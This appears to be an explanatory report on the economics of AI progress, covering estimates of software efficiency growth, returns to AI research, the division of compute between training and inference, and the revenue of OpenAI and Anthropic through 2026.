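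In 2025 Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated that software efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe this estimate as covering the whole development process. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Ho, lists the same work's estimate as a factor of 3 and describes it as mostly about pretraining, since companies publish little about the compute they use afterwards. Ho's best guess for all of training is a factor of 10 a year. Ho bases this judgment on several studies and admits that it might change from one day to the next.

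Other estimates are higher than 3.5 times a year. A 2025 analysis by Ho and others for the Epoch Capabilities Index gives 6 times a year with its main method and 20 times with another. Aaron Scher looked for models that matched older ones with less training compute and found a median improvement of 16 times a year.

| Estimate | Training covered | Method | Gain per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
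| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Statistical model | 3–3.5× | 2–40× |
| Capabilities Index analysis, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Statistical model | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Matching models of equal capability | 16× | 2–200× |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | Judgment | 10× | 2–50× |

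The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different gains. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. A study of pretraining alone misses this gain, but the gain was a single step and does not establish a yearly rate.

Matching models by capability leaves very few data points, which can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year. The statistical models use more data but depend on stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 model assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill pointed out that the companies with the most compute may also have the best software, in which case the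 true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also distort estimates of efficiency gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Studies that count only the small model's compute record a huge efficiency gain, but the small model could not have existed without the large one. Distillation therefore helps others catch up with the frontier more than it helps the leading developer move ahead, and the leader's progress matters most in the loop between investment and capability.

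Simpler comparisons support a rate of several times a year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2 (2019) fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 (2020) with a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model's much better score on a general knowledge test implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 times from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3 times based on the falling prices of open models. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks because the price-based estimate concerns the cost of running models, while the others mostly concern training.

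Over three years, an efficiency gain of 3 times per year compounds to 27-fold on the same chips, while a gain of 10 times per year compounds to 1,000-fold.

### When the gain depends on scale

Multiplying Q by S assumes that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models. They removed modern improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7-fold.

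By contrast, the gain from the transformer, the design that has dominated language models since 2017, grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM, the leading earlier design, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023 but far below that year's largest training runs, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. Including smaller improvements, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. For small training runs, it was less than 100-fold, or no more than 1.5 times a year, even with generous allowances for better data.

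The measured rate of software progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the network for each input. Compared with an LSTM, software efficiency improves by 63 percent a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress is zero. The example includes no new inventions after the first year, so all the apparent progress comes from larger training runs.

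This matters for the law of effective compute because slower growth in hardware could also slow the measured growth in software. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which effective compute equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, where A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until companies train with more compute. They also offer a more optimistic reading of the evidence, in which researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected compute to grow, and might find others if it stopped growing.

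The experiments are stronger evidence for scale dependence than for the exact numbers. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the results by about five orders of magnitude in compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data quality or post-training, and better settings for the LSTM could narrow its gap with the transformer. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation. Scale therefore probably explains a large part of past software progress, but not all of it. The single S in *GATE* cannot separate that part from the rest, as its developers acknowledge.

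### Returns to research

To predict future efficiency, a model also needs to know how much progress additional research brings. Returns to research are the percentage growth in efficiency for each percent of growth in research effort. Economists can infer them without measuring λ and φ separately. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the benefit of growing effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which means that λ × (growth of effort) = φ × (growth of efficiency). Rearranging gives:

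returns to research = λ / φ = growth of efficiency / growth of effort

AI research effort combines labor and compute, and Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of research spending. This is valid if companies choose the mix of inputs that minimizes cost, because each input's share then equals its elasticity. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of two thirds and labor one third. If compute grows at a continuous annual rate of 1.3 and labor at 0.85, effort grows at 1.15. Software efficiency roughly triples each year, a continuous rate of about 1.1, so the returns to research effort (efficiency growth divided by effort growth) are about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives returns of exactly 1.

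The estimated returns to research depend heavily on the estimate of software progress. If research effort and efficiency both triple each year, returns are 1. With the same growth in effort, returns are 2.1 if efficiency grows by a factor of 10 each year and about 0.7 if it grows by a factor of 2.1. Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs, in which case attributing all of it to research overstates the returns.

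The ratio is also valid only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. If progress is speeding up, the ratio understates the returns, because some of the benefit of the extra effort has not yet appeared. Research effort may have changed abruptly in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues uses growth rates from before that change.

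Economists often instead report β, the measure of diminishing returns in the Jones model. With λ set to 1, β is the inverse of the returns to research. It determines how much research effort must rise to keep growth constant each time efficiency doubles.

| Field | β | Effort needed after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| AI software | about 1 | 2 times as much |
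| Whole economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much |

The values for chips and the whole economy come from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They compared growth in each area with spending on its research, adjusted for researchers' wages. Keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, but chips improved so much that β is still low. Davidson's 2023 report reached a similar value from the price and speed of graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. It estimated returns of 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, which corresponds to a β of about 0.14 to 0.23. Both studies have to estimate research effort from the spending of companies that also make other products, and neither shows whether the trend will continue as chips approach physical limits.

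The value for the whole economy has a weaker connection to research. Bloom and colleagues measured productivity as the part of output that labor and capital do not explain. Education, regulation and measurement errors also affect this remainder, so slow productivity growth may be weak evidence that ideas have become harder to find.

For software, β is 1 if returns are 1. *GATE* starts from returns of 1.25, an average over areas such as image recognition and computer chess, which gives a β of 0.8. But its equations use money as the input, and the 0.35 conversion from spending to labor lowers the returns. Per dollar, the default values of φ/λ are 0.55 for hardware and 2.3 for software. Copying a β between a model that measures effort in researchers and one that measures it in dollars would therefore give badly wrong results.

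### Can labor replace compute in research?

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which require chips. If AI systems supplied unlimited research labor while the number of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well additional thinking can replace additional experiments. Economists often represent this with the following formula, in which K is experimental compute and L is research labor, both relative to today's levels:

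R = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is zero or positive, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute, but when ρ is negative, fixed compute limits R. At ρ = −0.2, the labor term vanishes as L becomes infinite, and R approaches (½)⁻⁵, or 32 times its current level. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* likewise gives a maximum of about 30 for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. A small change in ρ changes the limit greatly. At ρ = −0.5, it is 4 times the current level.

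Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how companies responded to changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, companies should switch strongly toward whichever becomes cheaper. Their basic model indicated that labor and compute are substitutes. Their second model measured experimental compute relative to the size of frontier models, on the assumption that useful experiments must grow as those models grow. It indicated that labor and compute are complements, in which case a fixed amount of compute would limit progress even if labor were unlimited.

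Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive because four companies provide little data and the answer depends on whether larger models require larger experiments, which is unknown. *GATE* treats research spending as a single input, so the question does not arise in that model. Ho and Whitfill show that it can matter even when ρ is zero and there is no absolute limit. If compute then has a weight of two thirds, holding it fixed cuts the returns to research to a third of their usual value.

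An AI company could test this directly by randomly giving its research teams different amounts of labor and compute. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. The cheapest option is a survey asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

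## How is compute divided between training and inference?

A chip can't train the next AI model and serve users of the current one at the same time. Inference brings in revenue now, and training produces better AI models to sell later, so a model of the feedback loop needs a rule for dividing compute between training and inference.

### A fixed cost and a cost per use

Training is a fixed cost because it produces the model's weights, a large set of numbers that a company can copy onto any number of chips without training again. Inference adds a cost with each use, since every answer takes new computation.

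A single inference uses far less compute than training, but a popular model's inferences can soon add up to as much compute as its training run. A 2023 Epoch AI report gives the rule of thumb that one inference takes about the square root of the compute used in training. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 10¹³ FLOP per inference, so ten trillion inferences would use as much compute as the training run. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, a figure quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. At that rate, if each inference produces one token, ten trillion inferences would take about 100 days.

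A company can spread the cost of training over more users, but not the cost of inference. Some analysts therefore expect inference to become a lasting expense as models use more compute to reason before answering. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly, so a task that is expensive to run this year may soon be cheap.

### Exchanging one for the other

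Developers can often reach the same performance with less training and more inference, or the reverse. A weaker model can make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one, while a better-trained model may need only one attempt. *GATE* represents this with the formula:

capability = T × n^(1/m)

*GATE* calculates a model's capability as T × n^(1/m), where T is the effective compute of the largest training run and n is the inference compute the model uses on a task, as a multiple of the minimum. Increasing inference compute by a factor of 10ᵐ has the same effect as increasing training compute tenfold, and *GATE* takes m to be between 1 and 2. If m = 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP that uses 100 times the minimum inference compute has a capability of 10³⁰ × 100^(1/2) = 10³¹, the same as a model trained with ten times as much compute that uses the minimum.

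In the same example, tasks within reach of a 10³⁰ FLOP model still run on the minimum inference compute. A task that calls for a 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP model needs nine times its minimum, and one that calls for a 10³¹ FLOP model needs 100 times. If 100 is also the upper limit on n, anything harder is impossible until someone trains a larger model. In *GATE*, training therefore makes new tasks possible and reduces the inference compute needed for the hardest tasks that were already possible.

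The limits on n come from the 2023 Epoch AI report, which estimated how far each of several techniques can stretch the exchange.

| Technique | Evidence from | Change in training compute | Change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | Language models | Up to 16× more | Up to 5× less |
| Pruning (deleting unimportant weights) | Image models | About 10× more | About 10× less |
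| Searching through possible moves | The board game Hex | Up to 40× less | Up to 40× more |
| Many attempts, costly to check | Code and mathematics | Up to 10× less | Up to 28× more |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | Code and mathematics | Up to 1,000× less | Up to 1,000,000× more |

The last row applies to few jobs outside programming and formal proofs, because most work has no easy automatic test. Combining techniques usually saves less than the product of their separate savings, and the report's estimate of the total saving is 100-fold to 1,000-fold at most. Training and inference compute can also stop being interchangeable at high performance. In the board game Hex, weak players could use more search in place of training, or the reverse, but near-perfect play needed a particular amount of both.

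This is weak evidence for applying a single value of m to the whole economy. The report had no estimate for chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Reasoning models have since made that technique central.

### Increasing returns from deployment

In March 2025, Epoch AI argued that training once and deploying many copies gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output. The argument needs two assumptions. First, twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much. Second, the exchange between training and inference has a constant slope. With I for inference compute, the only formula that satisfies both is:

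output = constant × I × T^m

Doubling inference compute (I) doubles output, because there are twice as many copies. Doubling training compute (T) multiplies output by 2^m, because each copy does more with the same inference compute. Doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1+m). For example, suppose m is 1 and a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10²⁶ for inference. Adding another 10²⁶ FLOP to either one doubles its output, and adding that much to each quadruples it.

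The first assumption is reasonable for the quantity of work but not for its value. Four times as many lines of code are worth four times as much only if buyers would take them all at the old price, and Epoch AI leaves out price changes. If the price halved, the company's revenue would double rather than quadruple, and it would no longer show increasing returns.

The second assumption cannot hold forever, because indefinite increasing returns would eventually let a company produce a token with less than one floating-point operation, which is impossible. Epoch AI therefore limits the claim to training runs below a threshold that varies by task, beyond which further training no longer helps. Below the threshold, the exchange only has to work while the ratio of training to inference stays within fixed bounds. This much weaker requirement still gives increasing returns for some number of doublings,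 though the argument does not establish how many, which is an empirical question.

Epoch AI gives the example of an economy in which AI systems make chips that never wear out, with half the chips training models and half running them. It reasons informally that each doubling of the chip stock also doubles T, which with m = 1 would double the stock's growth rate. The equations give a weaker effect because T is the accumulated total of past training, which grows proportionally more slowly than the chip stock when the stock's growth is accelerating. Starting from one unit of each, the chip stock equals (T² + 1)/2, so once both are large, doubling the chips raises T and the growth rate by only about 41 percent. Growth still accelerates without limit, but only because the example has no depreciation, scarce materials or human bottlenecks.

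### The case for a roughly even split

Ege Erdil, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of the best allocation, noticed that OpenAI seemed to spend about as much on a year of inference as on training a model, and asked why. Suppose m is 1 and a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. It could get the same performance with 10 units for each, which reduces the total from 101 to 20. Shifting compute from inference to training keeps reducing the total until the two amounts are equal.

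For other slopes m, raising training compute by 1 percent adds 1 percent to the training bill and cuts the inference bill by about m percent at the same performance. The total is lowest when the added training cost equals the inference saving, so training should cost m times as much as inference. Its share of the total is then m / (1 + m), or two thirds when m = 2. At that slope, a lab that spends 150 units on each could raise training by 26 percent, cut inference by 37 percent, and get the same performance for 283 units instead of 300. If the lab already spent 200 on training and 100 on inference, the same change would raise the total to 315.

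Even large errors in m change the split only moderately. With *GATE*'s range of 1 to 2, training gets between 50 and 67 percent of compute. One use would take more than ten times as much compute as the other only if m were above 10 or below 0.1, and the 2023 estimates give little support for either. The split that minimizes cost also maximizes output in the increasing-returns formula, so the two arguments rely on the same slope.

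If the rule fails, Epoch AI thinks the most likely reason is that companies have run out of ways to trade training compute for inference compute. Once a lab has trained its model as heavily as is useful, inference will take up most of the compute budget if demand keeps growing. The rule also assumes that the lab knows future demand when it trains. If demand is ten times higher than expected, the lab has trained too little and uses more compute than necessary on every answer, though it can correct this with the next model.

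### Three allocation rules

The AI Futures Model allocates fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and running AI coders. This keeps the model simple and its results easy to trace, but the split cannot change when AI coders become more useful or customers want more inference.

In *GATE*, the planner chooses the split between training and inference each simulated year, weighing the tasks a larger model would automate against the extra AI workers the same compute could run. The compute given to training then adds to the largest run, as though the world were continuously training one model. *GATE* justifies this by arguing that recent training makes up most of the total when budgets grow exponentially. If training compute quadruples each year, the last twelve months account for three quarters of all training compute to date.

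The planner eventually stops training. Once the largest run is big enough for AI to do every task with the minimum inference compute, more training gains nothing, so the best training share is zero. This happens somewhat after AI first becomes able to do every task. In the example with m = 2 and n = 100, AI can do every task when the largest run is a tenth of its final size, and the planner may keep training to reduce the compute needed to run the hardest tasks.

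The result of zero training compute comes from the model's simplifications and is not a forecast about AI companies, which would have reasons to keep training. *GATE* notes that training can lower the cost of tasks AI already does, for instance by distilling a large model into a small one, but its equations hold each task's minimum cost constant. It also lists the fixed set of tasks as a limitation, since new kinds of work may appear. In addition, the model's planner has no competitors.

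A company weighs sales today against sales of its next model. If it expects its sales to triple, it has reason to train more now, because a better model will save inference compute on three times as much work. If it expects a rival to overtake the model within months, it has less time to recover the cost of training. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) comes closest to modeling this choice. It combines scaling laws, which relate a model's quality to its size and training data, with a firm that maximizes revenue minus the costs of training and inference.

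In Hao and Merrill's model, when compute is the limiting factor, a firm increases both model size and training data almost in proportion to hardware efficiency. When data is the limiting factor, improvements in data efficiency lead the firm to train larger models and spend more. Hao and Merrill find that actual trends in training spending fit only the most permissive versions of the compute-limited case. If data is scarce, or if hardware stops improving, companies are spending more on training than would maximize profit. A planner who considers only social costs and benefits would miss this possibility.

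### What the companies spend

The most detailed public figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Using press reports of documents shown to investors, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the company spent $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. About $500 million of the R&D compute, or 10 percent, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

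The total is uncertain because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter, and because You had to guess that OpenAI was spreading one research expense over two years. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. It is more certain that final training runs made up a low share of R&D compute spending. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive of these runs, and even You's high estimates for its chips, duration and rental price together give a cost of about $1.2 billion, or 24 percent of that spending.

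The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. Final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai had R&D compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million, far smaller than OpenAI's, so the pattern is not limited to large companies.

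MiniMax's higher share may mean that a company behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what works, although Z.ai is also behind and has nearly the same share as OpenAI. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million. Without any of the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu also caution that they measured spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

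Data on inference shares are scarcer. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI takes a figure of $4.1 billion for R&D compute from press reports and estimates inference compute at $2.7 billion, based on a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. For OpenAI in 2025, Epoch AI cites projected R&D compute of about $9 billion. It says OpenAI's commitment of roughly $50 billion for 2026 is about triple its 2025 compute budget, which implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion and leaves about $8 billion for inference.

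| Company and year | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share | Slope m that would make the split optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | About $8 billion | 53% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 1.5 |

These splits agree fairly well with Erdil's rule if all R&D counts as training, which is reasonable if experiments grow in proportion to final runs. Each dollar of final training then comes with nine dollars of experiments, so 1 percent more training adds 1 percent to total R&D spending, and the same balance between training and inference applies. If experiments are instead a separate cost, the rule covers only final runs and inference. OpenAI's 2024 spending of $0.5 billion on final runs and $1.8 billion on inference would imply a slope of about 0.3, well below *GATE*'s range.

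Timing also affects the comparison, because R&D in one year produces models that customers mostly use in the next. If OpenAI's inference spending tripled in 2025, growing about as fast as its revenue, it would have reached $5.4 billion, close to the $5 billion spent on R&D compute in 2024. The fall in OpenAI's R&D share from 74 to 53 percent may be real, but the totals behind the two shares come from different sources, and one was inferred from a rounded ratio.

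Total spending on compute in 2026 is better known than its division between training and inference. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, but that figure covers all uses.

None of these shares can be used directly in *GATE*, because its planner divides the whole world's compute. Companies outside the leading labs use most of that compute and may divide it quite differently.

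### Experiments do not fit a two-way split

A model that divides compute only between training and inference must either count experiments as one of the two or leave them out. If a modeler counts OpenAI's whole 2024 R&D budget as training, the model overstates the largest run by up to a factor of ten. In the *GATE* example, raising capability by a factor of ten takes 100 times more inference. If the modeler counts only final runs, the model omits two thirds of OpenAI's compute, along with the experiments that led to better algorithms. *GATE* has no experimental compute. Its planner uses all effective compute to train or run AI workers and pays for software research in dollars, so researchers in the model never compete with customers for chips.

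The size of a company's largest training run can be a misleading guide to its total research compute, because final runs can shrink while research grows. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, once experiments are included.

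Inference also has more than one use, because companies increasingly run models for their own researchers. This inference earns no revenue directly and trains no model, but it contributes to the research behind the next one. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values this internal use at the prices outside customers pay. Monthly doubling cannot last long. If total compute stayed constant, a use that took 1 percent of it would take 64 percent six months later. Even a few months of such growth would make fixed shares of compute out of date.

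AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, divides the leading company's future compute into five uses: 35 percent for experiments, 20 percent for synthetic data, 5 to 10 percent for running AI researchers, and about 20 percent each for training runs and serving customers. Training's share of this budget could be about 20 percent or about 80 percent, depending on whether the first three uses count as training. These shares are projections, and the actual ones are largely unknown. Cunningham and colleagues model training, experiments and research inference separately, but they found no data on the share of R&D spending that goes to research inference.

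## How does better AI turn into revenue?

Inference earns money only when customers have work that a model can do and are willing to pay for it. *GATE* models AI's effect on the economy task by task and adds up the effect on total output. The AI Futures Project instead fits a curve that relates capability directly to a leading company's revenue, without modeling tasks. *GATE* explains more about why AI is valuable, but anyone can compare the curve's revenue figures with company accounts.

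### Tasks and digital workers

*GATE* treats all human work as a range of tasks, ordered from the easiest for AI to the hardest. Capability, X, is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upward if the model also uses extra inference compute. The share of tasks that AI can do is:

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [1 − log₁₀(F / X) / G]

The formula has three parameters. The first, f₀, is the share of tasks that AI can do at the start, inferred from current spending on compute. F is the effective compute at which AI can do every task. G, the "FLOP gap", is the number of powers of ten between F and the level at which automation starts to rise. Below that level the share stays at f₀, and above F it stays at 100 percent.

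Suppose f₀ is 10 percent, F is 10³⁶ FLOP and G is 6. AI can do 10 percent of tasks until capability passes 10³⁰ FLOP. After that, each tenfold increase adds another 15 percent of all tasks, so AI can do 55 percent of them at 10³³ FLOP. If G were 3, the share would not start rising until 10³³ FLOP and would then rise twice as fast. The gap, a concept from Davidson's 2023 report, is very uncertain, so users can choose from a wide range of values. The developers chose the logarithmic shape for simplicity, and the rest of the model would work with any other shape.

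*GATE* measures AI's work in digital workers, meaning the number of people needed to do the same work. For each task, this number is the inference compute that the planner assigns to the task, divided by the compute needed to match one person. If matching one person on a task for a year takes 10²² FLOP, an H100 running all year supplies about three digital workers. The compute needed per worker rises exponentially from the easiest tasks to the hardest.

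The model then combines the amounts of work done on all tasks, Wᵢ, into a total, W:

W = [average of Wᵢ^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ)

The formula has the same form as the one that combines labor and compute in research. *GATE* allows only negative values of ρ, so the tasks that AI cannot do limit the output of the whole economy, just as a builder with unlimited architects still needs bricklayers.

Suppose ρ is −1 and AI can do half of all tasks, with unlimited digital workers for them. If the people who did those tasks stay idle, total work can at most double. If they all move to the remaining tasks, it can quadruple. When AI can do 90 percent of tasks, the limits are 10 times and 100 times the original amount, respectively. By default, *GATE* lets everyone move at once, which it describes as a relatively aggressive assumption. Users can choose the opposite extreme, in which nobody ever changes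 tasks.

Output, Y, depends on the total work and on other inputs:

Y = A × W^(1−α−μ) × K^α × M^μ

K is capital other than computing hardware, M is land and other resources in fixed supply, and A, which stays constant, is productivity from sources other than AI. If the exponent on W were 0.6 and the other inputs did not change, 100 times as much work would raise output 16-fold.

How much of this output becomes revenue for AI companies depends on competition and prices. If several companies sell similar models, customers may keep most of the gain. *GATE* uses a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure. The planner also puts digital workers on a task as soon as they are worth their cost, while a real business may take years to reorganize its work. *GATE* is therefore better suited to estimating how valuable AI could become than to forecasting next year's sales.

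### From a capability index to sales

The AI Futures Project's 2026 formula for the leading developer's annualized revenue is:

revenue = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / 15)

E is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and index score. The 15 comes from the historical record, in which revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters estimate that the index is at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, so revenue would grow tenfold every year if the curve stayed the same. In their model, the index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so revenue has a constant elasticity with respect to effective compute.

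Linking revenue to capability instead of the date lets the forecast account for changes in the pace of AI progress. If data center construction slows, the capability index and revenue both rise more slowly. If AI speeds up AI research, both rise faster.

Past data, however, give little reason to predict revenue from capability rather than from the date. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends over time to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, starting when each company's revenue reached $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the trends explain 99 and 98 percent of the variation, respectively. As long as the capability index also rises steadily, a curve based on it will fit about as well as one based on the date.

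The tenfold figure also fits Anthropic's record much better than OpenAI's. OpenAI was the larger company until 2026, and its revenue grew only 3.4-fold per 15 index points, assuming the index rose 15 points every year.

The forecasters acknowledge that the curve leaves out other influences on revenue, including the share of compute that a company uses for inference and its profit margin on inference. Even if those stayed constant, revenue might not follow an exponential function of the index. The forecasters use judgment to allow for these limits. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and set current growth at 5 to 7 times a year. If the index rises 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue would then take about 18 to 21 points. Growth has to slow eventually, because at tenfold a year $100 billion of revenue would become $100 trillion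 in three years, roughly the size of the world economy.

An exponential curve also depends on an assumption about what customers value, which a capability index does not measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch of work. Since success cannot exceed 100 percent, this engineer will eventually see little difference between a good model and a better one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and keeps benefiting from every improvement. The revenue added by another 15 points on the index depends on how many customers resemble each engineer.

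### What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned

OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, and its annualized revenue reached $1 billion during 2023. The table shows annualized revenue since then, in billions of dollars. The combined figures up to August 2026 come from You and Bye, and OpenAI's year-end figures come from Friar. Some rows do not add up exactly because the sources round differently.

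| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Annual pace of combined growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2 | about 0.1 | 2.1 | |
| Start of 2025 | 6 | 1 | 6.5 | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | over 20 | 9 | 30 | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 | 7.5× |
| End of October 2026 | about 50 | 81 | about 131 | about 2.5× |

Anthropic's October figure comes from a regulatory filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's figure is less certain. The company had indicated annualized revenue of $70 billion for September, but then told investors that the figure was $20 billion lower (The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, 2026). A day after the lower figure emerged, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year (Dina,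 *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, 2026). At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

Annualized revenue can overstate a company's yearly revenue because it extrapolates from a short period, which may include a brief surge in usage. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription revenue by 12, then adds the two.

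Anthropic's quarterly accounts suggest that this has not been a serious problem so far. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reports revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second. Four times the second-quarter figure is $46 billion, close to the $47 billion of annualized revenue that Anthropic passed in May. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of 2.4 from the first quarter to the second, but only 1.5 from the second to the third.

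It is too early to call this a lasting slowdown. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $6 billion in August and September together, and by $10 billion in October, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). You and Bye had already noticed signs of slower growth in August. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. But You and Bye warn against relying on such calculations, because press reports give imprecise dates and amounts.

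The companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently. When a customer buys access to a model from a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the part that the provider passes on. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $30, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and OpenAI reports $70, though each ends up with $70. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is therefore smaller than it appears in the table, and the combined totals mix two definitions of revenue. Growth rates are less affected, as long as the share of sales through cloud platforms stays about the same.

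### Does compute drive revenue or follow it?

In the figures Friar published in January 2026, OpenAI's revenue stayed roughly proportional to its power capacity. Annualized revenue per gigawatt was $10 billion in 2023 and 2024 and about $10.5 billion in 2025.

Several explanations would produce this pattern. Compute may limit sales, because a company short of chips has to turn customers away or restrict their use. OpenAI may instead be spending its revenue on compute. Better algorithms could also raise both compute and revenue, by attracting customers and by persuading investors to pay for more hardware. Friar describes causes in both directions, saying that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes behind it, and that OpenAI commits capital in stages as it sees real demand. If the company buys compute to match the demand it expects, compute and revenue will rise together even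 in years when extra chips would not have increased sales.

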